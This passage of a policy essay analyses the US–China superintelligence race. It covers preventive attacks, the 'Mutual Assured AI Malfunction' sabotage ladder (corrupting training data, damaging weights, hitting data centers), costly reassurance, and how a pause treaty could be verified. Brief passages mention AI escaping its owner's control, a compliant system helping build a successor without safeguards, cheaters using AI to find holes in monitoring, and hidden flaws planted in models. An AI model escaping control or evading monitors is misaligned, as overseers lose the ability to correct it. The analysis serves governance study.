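A worse disaster makes a strike less attractive. With π at 0.9 and I at 1, the prize has to be worth more than about 12 to justify a strike if the disaster's harm is 100, and more than about 112 if it is 1,000. In the model's AI race, however, waiting does nothing to reduce the danger because the rival goes ahead anyway, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. This result depends on treating the rival's progress as unstoppable, so it has little bearing on a race that the rivals could agree to end, or one in which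 each could stop the other.

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument, then show that each also makes a race dangerous.

| Premise | Conclusion in favor of racing | Katzke and Futerman's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage.** | The United States has to be first. | Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. A system that strong would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. |
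| **The advantage comes very quickly.** | A short lead is enough. | Developers would have little time to find methods of control that still work on much stronger systems. |
| **Governments are well informed and put survival first.** | China will race, so America must. | China will also understand what the American project means, and both would prefer that nobody built such a system. |
| **An American victory would protect liberal democracy.** | The winner's identity matters more than the risks of racing. | The few people in control of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans. |

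They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might hide its project, but its data centers and energy use would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the system, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

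The reply about an unaware rival is the weakest of the three. A government might race as a precaution, hoping to finish before its rival takes an interest. CNAS finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, which gives this plan some chance of working. But it also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, and an open American effort to win would presumably make it higher still.

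Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game described earlier. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

Another of their examples shows how much this depends on trust. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would then go ahead. Restraint is better only if an agreement brings the chance of China building one below 10%. The racers' own assumptions therefore give them strong reasons to want a deal,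 but don't show that a deal would be safe.

### When a government might attack first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival before it becomes too strong to resist. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964.

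*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that AI would lead to a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's program. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. The risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States has accepted some risk of nuclear war over a change in the balance of power before, in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, gives the two countries another reason to fight.

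*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, sets out a framework of the conditions that create pressure for preventive war. Patell and Guest place its assessment of the danger among the lowest and that of Hendrycks and colleagues among the highest. According to the AI newsletter Import AI, RAND's answer is that the race could make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter also points out that briefing leaders on how much AI could change the world might make them more willing to attack.

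Some American analysts already want the government to study sabotage as an option. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Data centers have also become targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country has nuclear weapons.

The form of the attack matters as much as the motive. If a government considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, an attack makes sense only if it reduces the chance of subjugation by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. To use invented numbers, a cyberattack that cut the chance of subjugation from 30% to 25% and added one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war would be worthwhile. A missile strike that cut the chance of subjugation from 30% to 10% but added 25 points to the risk of nuclear war would not be, even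 though it would do far more damage to the rival's project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this temptation to attack could keep the peace. In the regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The three writers believe the United States and China are already close to this situation, whether or not either has announced it.

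The proposal depends on AI projects being easier to attack than to defend. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would also struggle to cool the computers or add more chips later. A bunker also wouldn't stop disloyal employees or hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most companies, a spy needs only an unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software.

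They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, damage the model's weights or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developer may blame bad luck.
3. Open cyberattack. Hackers delete code, or shut down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
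4. Physical attack on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they prefer cyberattacks because these do less diplomatic damage. They also want each side to make its escalation ladder clear in advance, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell an ordinary AI service from a bid for dominance. Governments could agree not to fortify their data centers, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses.

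The same paper rejects a voluntary halt because militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger one, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Yet its plan eventually calls for inspections, formal understandings and perhaps switches that let both countries turn a project off together. With all of these, MAIM would look much like an agreement to limit AI that punishes breakout with sabotage, except that the threat would come before the agreement.

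MAIM's designers also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals, but MAIM works only if a rival's intelligence service can get into their systems. Many of the flaws that let in a government would also let in criminals. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity because it would keep rivals out.

### Would the threat work?

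Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

| Claim | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.** | A small lead could grow quickly, and an American system that escaped control would threaten China too. | Nuclear deterrence might survive, and Chinese leaders may not take the danger seriously. | about 70% |
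| **China then delays American AI by at least six months.** | Governments take great risks to protect their independence. | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing models. | about 60% |
| **The United States then backs down to avoid a world war.** | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. | Leaders may think China is bluffing, or that giving in would look weak. | about 60% |

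Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. If each were ten points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, 15%. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still probably fail. Delaney adds that even a successful standoff might not last, because either side could attempt a secret breakout.

The second claim depends on whether China could see the danger in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments will watch chips and data centers and miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. Progress might also come in sudden bursts or be spread across many laboratories.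 Spying can provoke a rival, because agents who monitor a project could also steal from it.

False alarms are as dangerous as missed breakthroughs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of making a real bid for dominance in any given year, and that an intelligence agency detects 90% of such bids but raises a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Only about 27% of its alarms would be real. Most alarms about any rare event will be false unless false alarms are even rarer than the event. If a rival knows that a false alarm could bring an attack, it may decide to attack first.

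Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice an acceleration that took months or years. This addresses the worry about missed breakthroughs better than the worry about false alarms. To prevent false alarms, governments would need some way to reassure each other.

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide when to act. The leading country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that its rival never had an obvious moment to respond. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. A rival could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. But the leading country may mistake minor sabotage for ordinary spying.

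Sabotage may also achieve too little. If the United States is nine months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months still leaves it three months ahead, and angers its government. It could respond by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground. Delaney replies that today's computing power is concentrated and easy to damage, and that such precautions would also take time. China might also plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which would make generals reluctant to rely on it. A six-month delay would be much more useful if the two governments used it to negotiate.

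The strongest doubts concern physical attacks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of RAND, responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarizes their objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: the threat isn't believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to block it, which gives each side a reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Rehman and his coauthors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

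Mazarr also disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which depended on each superpower's ability to retaliate after an attack. MAIM instead requires each side to be ready to strike first, so in Jervis's terms it relies on a first-strike advantage.

Together these objections leave MAIM without a threat that is both believable and likely to cause a long delay. Governments already spy on each other and break into networks, so threats of hacking are believable, but hacking may cause only short delays. Missile strikes might cause long ones, but few leaders would believe a threat to launch them. The most likely result is a good deal of friction and theft, which may slow the leading state without stopping it.

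That friction could still affect willingness to pause, because a leader that expects rivals to damage or copy its work has less to gain by racing alone. This removes part of the temptation that creates a prisoner's dilemma. Delaney adds that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably be willing to limit its own in return, which would make a mutual slowdown easier for Washington to accept. But if China kept building while it sabotaged American projects, the United States would have good reason to retaliate rather than slow down.

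### Promising not to use the advantage

Another approach is to reassure the rival. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither country would gain absolute control at any single moment. If he is right, neither has much reason for a preventive war. He grants that leaders who believed otherwise might act violently, but he sees little sign so far that either government thinks this way.

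Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States may actually gain a decisive advantage. They ask whether it could convince other countries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival, and they call such reassurance a strategy of restraint. This would be in America's own interest, since a war with another great power would be extremely damaging even if America won. The government would have to make the promise, even though private companies build the models. Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

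Two problems make such promises hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a decisive advantage would change what the United States could gain by breaking its promises. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The type shift problem is that the country's leaders, or their aims, may change. A Chinese leader could trust the current president completely and still worry about the next one, or about how absolute power would change the current one.

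A government usually makes a promise believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest divide these costly signals into four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the government pays | Example | Difficulty with a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | It may stop caring about its reputation. |
| **Sunk cost** | At once, whatever it does later | The immediate expense of mobilizing troops in a crisis | An aggressive government would pay too. |
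| **Installment cost** | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | An aggressive government would pay too. |
| **Reducible cost** | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Valuable assets left with a third party | Dominance may be worth more than the assets. |

Spending money works as a signal only if a peaceful government is willing to spend more than an aggressive one, but here the aggressive government is willing to spend more. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful government. An aggressive government also gains those 10, plus another 20 from dominating its rivals later. It will match any payment that a peaceful government would make, so the rival can't use the payment to tell which kind of government it faces.

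Reducible costs are more promising because they change what a government gains by keeping its word. For example, the United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States then attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, and they would have to be enormously valuable for the threat of losing them to outweigh the value of dominance.

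A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the threatening action impossible, or at least very difficult. Developers might build AI that lacks the skills to design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help its own government attack another country's sovereignty. Engineers might design weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would have no reason to fear American dominance.

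For now, nobody knows how to give such a guarantee. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training. A system that complies with the guarantee might help build a successor that doesn't. Even research that looks harmless could produce a weapon that works without AI. Rivals would also have to check every advanced system they knew about and satisfy themselves that no secret ones existed.

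Partial reassurance may be enough, however, because rivals are also uncertain about the threat. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America will get it if so, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 6%. Promises that cut the last figure to 20% would halve the risk to 3%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish. To reassure rivals, Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures, including regular diplomacy, respect for sovereignty in the written rules that guide AI models, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force.

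States can also show peaceful intentions through the forces they build, but Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that a convincing gesture usually leaves a state more vulnerable. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when outsiders can tell defensive forces from offensive ones and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. Many scholars expected this to be easiest when the forces can be told apart and defense has the advantage. Montgomery argues that aggressive states then buy defensive forces too, so buying them proves little, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control policies.

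AI meets the first of these conditions poorly, since the same model can serve attack and defense. If AI also gives attackers a large advantage, a government that gave up capabilities to prove its good faith could seriously endanger itself. Each side would then have good reason to wait until it could check what the other was giving up.

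## Checking compliance when cheating is dangerous

When AI makes attacking easier, rival governments gain more from an agreement to limit it, but each also risks more if the other cheats. A government that secretly broke the agreement might build a system that could disarm a compliant rival. Before signing, each side will want to know how likely it would be to detect a violation, and whether it could respond before the violator pulled ahead.

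### How likely detection has to be

Suppose two governments have agreed to pause, and each gets 0 while the deal holds, as in the earlier worked example. One of them considers developing AI in secret. It gains g if nobody notices. If the other side catches it, the deal ends, both go back to racing, and each loses D. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings an average of

(1 − p) × g − p × D

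This is no better than keeping the deal when

p ≥ g / (g + D)

The numbers below are again invented.

| Situation | Gain from undetected cheating (g) | Loss if both race (D) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack can disarm a rival** | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| **The prize doubles** | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| **A race does far more harm to both** | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| **The prize and the harm both double** | 8 | 6 | 57% |

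Verification is easier when both sides would share the harm if the deal broke down, because a cheater would suffer too, and harder when one side could exploit an advantage. In the earlier example where attack can only spread harm, a government that raced alone ended up 2 worse off even if nobody stopped it, so neither government needed inspectors to deter the other. Both might still want inspectors, because each has to trust the other before it will pause.

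The last row shows that the formula covers only the cheater's incentives. When the prize and the harm both double, the required chance of detection stays at 57%, but each missed violation may hurt the victim more. A government also can't be sure how its rival values the prize. If the rival's leaders think secret success is worth 20 instead of 4, deterring them would require about an 87% chance of detection rather than 57%.

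Inspectors can deter cheating without detecting or preventing every secret computation, however. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary wants to stay hidden, so it won't cheat if it is likely enough to be caught and the consequences are severe enough.

Verifiers have to find a secret project before it achieves breakout. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, their overall chance of having found it reaches 57% after about eight months and 73% after a little over a year. If the project could achieve breakout in three months, they would need a monthly chance of about 25% to reach 57% in time.

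The formula assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent government. If there were a 5% chance each year that they did, and any such accusation ended the deal, two honest governments would have about a 40% chance of losing the deal within ten years.

### When inspection gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments seldom limit their arms mainly because inspections would show a rival more than whether they are complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why limits are so rare, since a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect.

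In their model, one state may try to build a new weapon, and the other may respond by attacking or arming. The first state can stay closed, which leaves its rival with only spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. Greater openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve the rival's chances in a war. A workable deal has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: inspectors must see enough to make cheating a bad bet.
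- Security: they must not learn so much that their government would rather use the information than keep the deal.

Suppose inspectors must visit half of a country's military data centers to deter cheating, but visiting a third would reveal enough to plan a crippling attack. Then no schedule of visits could deter cheating without also exposing the country to attack.

In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, even if that state could quickly build a decisive weapon. With good enough monitoring, the rival would see the attempt at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. But the argument assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is more plausible for a missile factory than for a new training method that a few researchers have worked out.

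Coe and Vaynman find that how closely a country must be inspected depends on how quickly cheating would succeed and how much it would change the balance of power. Limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when it already has many. By the same reasoning, an AI limit requires less inspection if both sides keep forces that a modest secret advance couldn't overcome.

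Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

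The conflict is milder when the restricted activity takes place away from other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear bomb material at a small number of large plants. They might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise. Closed countries also have more to fear from inspectors than countries where a free press already reports on the economy and the armed forces.

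### Data centers, chips and algorithms

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which differs from Jervis's distinction between offense and defense. They also asked how widely armies and businesses use each technology, because inspecting a widely used technology can expose many secrets unrelated to it.

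| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range ballistic missiles. States have many ways to check a limit. | Warships and aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections. |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections but can accept them, because these reveal little else. | Cyber weapons, drones and space systems. States have reached almost no agreements. |

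Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right box a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest that governments limit what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. But a government can then respond only after the damage is done. That might be acceptable for a rule against hacking hospitals, but not if the violation could leave the victim unable to respond.

A pause avoids part of this problem because inspectors don't have to tell military AI from civilian AI. If the rule bans every training run above a certain size, they only have to find large runs. This makes detection more like checking nuclear plants, though both countries give up civilian benefits along with military ones. Inspections could still expose secrets, since the same data center may serve banks, researchers and an army.

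| Target of the limit | What helps inspectors | What a cheater could do | What inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data centers** | The largest are few, and they use enormous amounts of power. | Hide computers at a military site and refuse access. | The site's weak points, its users' data and the models it holds |
| **Chips** | A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. | Smuggle chips or build up a stockpile before the deal. | Where the armed forces keep their computers |
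| **Algorithms** | Only a fairly small group of researchers can advance the frontier. | Carry on research in secret, perhaps using AI in place of people. | The methods behind a country's lead |

Inspectors' findings about data centers are especially sensitive if governments expect sabotage, because an attacker could use a list of sites and their weak points to choose targets.

Engineers are trying to let inspectors check compliance without seeing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install monitoring hardware in each data center and build a jointly checked facility to examine sensitive data privately. Some other AI activities would probably be harder to verify, according to the report.

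*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how part of such a system could work:

1. Devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world compute a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that acts as a fingerprint.
2. An auditor later picks some of these fingerprints and demands the original data.
3. The operator sends the data to the private facility. If it sends something else, the fingerprint won't match.
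4. The facility checks whether the data complies with the rules.

The aim is to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. Another device would block hidden signals that the fingerprints can't catch. These measures don't help with data centers that inspectors don't know about, so inspectors also have to track chips.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes work on devices that operators could add to existing data centers, an approach meant to work between great powers even if neither trusts the other's chips. Researchers had mostly agreed on a first version but were still finalizing papers on its design. Barnett (2026) cautions in *The Closing Window* that monitoring tools must advance from prototypes and demonstrations to systems that can withstand attacks by a state. If governments didn't trust the tools, they could switch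 off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would reveal much less to the rival, but governments would lose the benefits of existing AI.

### Two designs, and a way to bargain for one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would be strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

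The draft would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to help detect violations. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, might expose sensitive information and doesn't yet have the political support it needs.

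Plan A allows much more development. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It describes a deal in which the United States and China rule out a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI. The two countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability until the mid-2030s, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until around 2040. Each government would move its chips to data centers that the other could inspect.

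| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | The size of training runs, and research toward superintelligence | The pace of AI progress, with a shared ceiling that rises over time |
| **What may continue** | Use of existing systems and small training runs | Construction of data centers and development below the ceiling |
| **How the parties check** | They locate chips, monitor their use and question researchers. | They trace chips, inspect data centers and publish frontier research as it happens. |
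| **How they handle breakout** | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the project | Each side can disable or destroy the other's new data centers. |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's designers expect to account for 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The designers estimate that a project using the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

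Publishing research as it happens is an unusual answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because it would leave the two countries with fewer secrets to hide from inspectors. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that a company could misbehave between monthly inspections, and that experts might disguise dangerous work as safety research. If everyone could read the logs, rival companies would have a reason to expose the deception. However, the leader would give up the methods behind its lead, and secret projects could use them too.

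Neither design can work until both governments agree to it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Inspectors would still have to confirm that both countries had slowed down. Renewed throttling could also punish a Chinese breakout, but it would not deter an American one.

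The threat works only if Washington can carry it out. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American technology controls as caught between bargaining with China and enforcing limits on chips and computing power, and considers a middle path more likely than either. If chips are smuggled past the controls, the United States has less to bargain with, and inspectors would later have to find those chips.

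### What happens if the deal collapses

An agreement can make the world more dangerous if it breaks down after the parties have built up the means to race faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to Plan A, which would let data centers grow while software stands still. Forethought calculates that total computing power under the plan would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that ten times the computing power makes a runaway cycle of AI improvement about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the cycle would therefore run about 25 times as fast as it would have at the start of the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

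The same estimate is why the designers worry less about hidden projects. Suppose that when the deal starts, the declared data centers could reach superintelligence in a year if unrestrained. The table compares the designers' estimate with a lower one, assuming that speed depends only on computing power.

| Effect of ten times the computing power | Time a project with 1.5% of the chips would need | Time the declared data centers would need after a hundredfold buildup |
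|---|---|---|
| **Five times faster** | About 19 years | About 15 days |
| **Twice as fast** | About 3.5 years | About 3 months |

If AI progress depends heavily on computing power, a small secret project is too slow to be a serious threat, but a collapse of the pause is extremely dangerous. If it depends less on computing power, there is more time to react after a collapse, but inspectors have to find smaller projects. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence within two years should expect today's largest data centers to get there much sooner.

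Plan A would respond to a collapse with "mutually assured compute destruction." The United States and China would each have to supply regular codes to keep the other's chips running. They might also build new data centers abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. The penalty resembles the sabotage regime described earlier, except that both governments would agree to it in advance.

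Forethought doubts this would work. A violation might have to be detected within days, while the cheater used millions of AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. The cheater might also have disabled the shutdown codes or prepared troops to defend its data centers. Even if it had done neither, the victim might not dare to respond, because it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. The fear of retaliation that keeps governments from launching nuclear strikes could here keep the victim from punishing the cheater.

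The damage would be enormous. To stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and AI-powered industry, and expect the same in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the exchange would widen the American lead in computing power. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has less than twice China's computing power, but destroying the new data centers would leave each country with the older chips it has in storage, and the American stockpile would be ten times the size of China's.

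This hesitation weakens even very good inspection. If a cheater has a 90% chance of being caught but thinks its rival is only 50% likely to act, it expects a 45% chance of punishment, which is below the 57% needed in the first example. Forethought suggests that the parties could let reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone could check it.

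Kokotajlo replies that the penalty should be harmful enough that governments use it only to stop something even worse, not to settle a trade dispute. He concedes that governments might not act on a violation they judged probably safe, and that their judgment might be wrong. He still thinks several years of slower, more open development would leave the world better off than its current course would.

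Forethought proposes the reverse arrangement, which would stop the construction of data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, the parties would need time to build more computing power before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A for three reasons. Governments can destroy a data center but can't make people forget an algorithm. Extra computing power lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient. And he expects new kinds of AI to cause more unexpected failures than larger versions of familiar ones.

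Forethought accepts that growth through computing power is probably safer while a deal lasts, and that software leaks more easily to secret projects. It still argues for starting with software, because governments could add data centers later, but persuading people to demolish valuable ones would be very hard. That argument is strongest while nobody has shown that violations can be detected within days. As the stock of chips grows, a cheater can gain more in less time, so Plan A's inspectors would have to keep getting better just to deter the same rival.

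### Outsiders and the passage of time

Two governments that honor a pause can still lose control of AI if developers in other countries continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Plan A would offer other countries access to AI, a share of the wealth it creates and data centers of their own. However, Forethought points out that a third power at the frontier would complicate the threat of destruction. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centers, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breakout.

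Published models are harder to deal with than countries. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer deletes a dangerous model, nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain. A limit therefore has to take effect before anyone trains such a model, and has to cover publishing weights as well as creating them.

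Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on the size of training runs. According to Barnett, estimates of how quickly they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^26 operations to train today. At the slower rate, a developer could train its equivalent within MIRI's limit of 10^24 after a little over four years, and at the faster rate after just over one. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. Research restrictions are among the hardest to check, and they would work much less well if AI could replace the researchers whom inspectors know about.

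After Plan A's release, some readers worried about an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. If both governments knew of it, each could use it without the other noticing. Inspection would then do little to deter cheating, and the deal would last only if each government feared the system too much to run it even in secret. In the detection formula, the gain from cheating would have to be zero or negative.

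Barnett argues that such developments are closing the window in which governments could restrain AI. He sorts them by how easily governments could reverse them:

- Almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, and the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models.
- Difficult: the spread of chips to unknown places, training across many small sites, and society's growing dependence on AI.
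- Reversible: refusal to accept inspections, weak enforcement, and the political influence of AI companies.

Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated and develop monitoring tools now, even if they don't want a pause. These steps cost much less than a pause and would make one possible later. Barnett works at MIRI, which favors a halt. He grants that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so his case is stronger for these preparations than for any particular deadline.

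Preparing for a ban can also backfire. Barnett warns that a government expecting a global ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect. Long negotiations could leave more computing power hidden than a quick deal would, especially if the parties announced the limit long before they began counting chips.

### Why the weaker side may refuse a freeze

A pause that holds every country at its current level preserves the leader's advantage. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing where the American writer mentioned that Washington and Moscow had worked toward nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Vaynman and Volpe likewise observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up with the United States.

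In the first example, a mutual pause was worth 0 to each government and a race was worth −3 to each. Suppose that freezing an unequal position is worth 4 to the leader and −4 to the follower. The follower would rather race. If the deal lets the follower close half the gap, the payoffs become 2 and −2, and both governments do better than in a race. If a race were worth −8 to each, the follower would accept even the original freeze. Shared harm from a race therefore makes an unequal deal easier to accept, and it also makes cheating easier to deter.

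An unequal deal also needs better inspection. If keeping the deal is worth c to a government, the required chance of detection becomes

(g − c) / (g + D)

With g at 4 and D at 3, the leader in the half-closed deal would comply if its chance of being caught was at least 29%, while the follower would comply only if its chance was at least 86%. The country with more reason to cheat may also be the more closed one, and so have more to fear from the inspectors who could catch it.

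Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they don't want any stability that preserves the status quo. This is a strong objection to a freeze, but a weaker one to a deal that improves China's position. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might welcome Plan A because an enforced tie is better than losing. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead can persuade itself that everything is under control.

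The terms that would attract Beijing to such a deal would also make it harder to sell in Washington. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in computing power and learn the best American methods, leaving it in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed. Forethought would prefer a version that better preserves the current balance, but China's objection to a freeze would then apply again. A gradual plan could let China catch up in steps, each after a successful inspection, so that the United States would give up part of its lead only as it gained confidence that China was complying.

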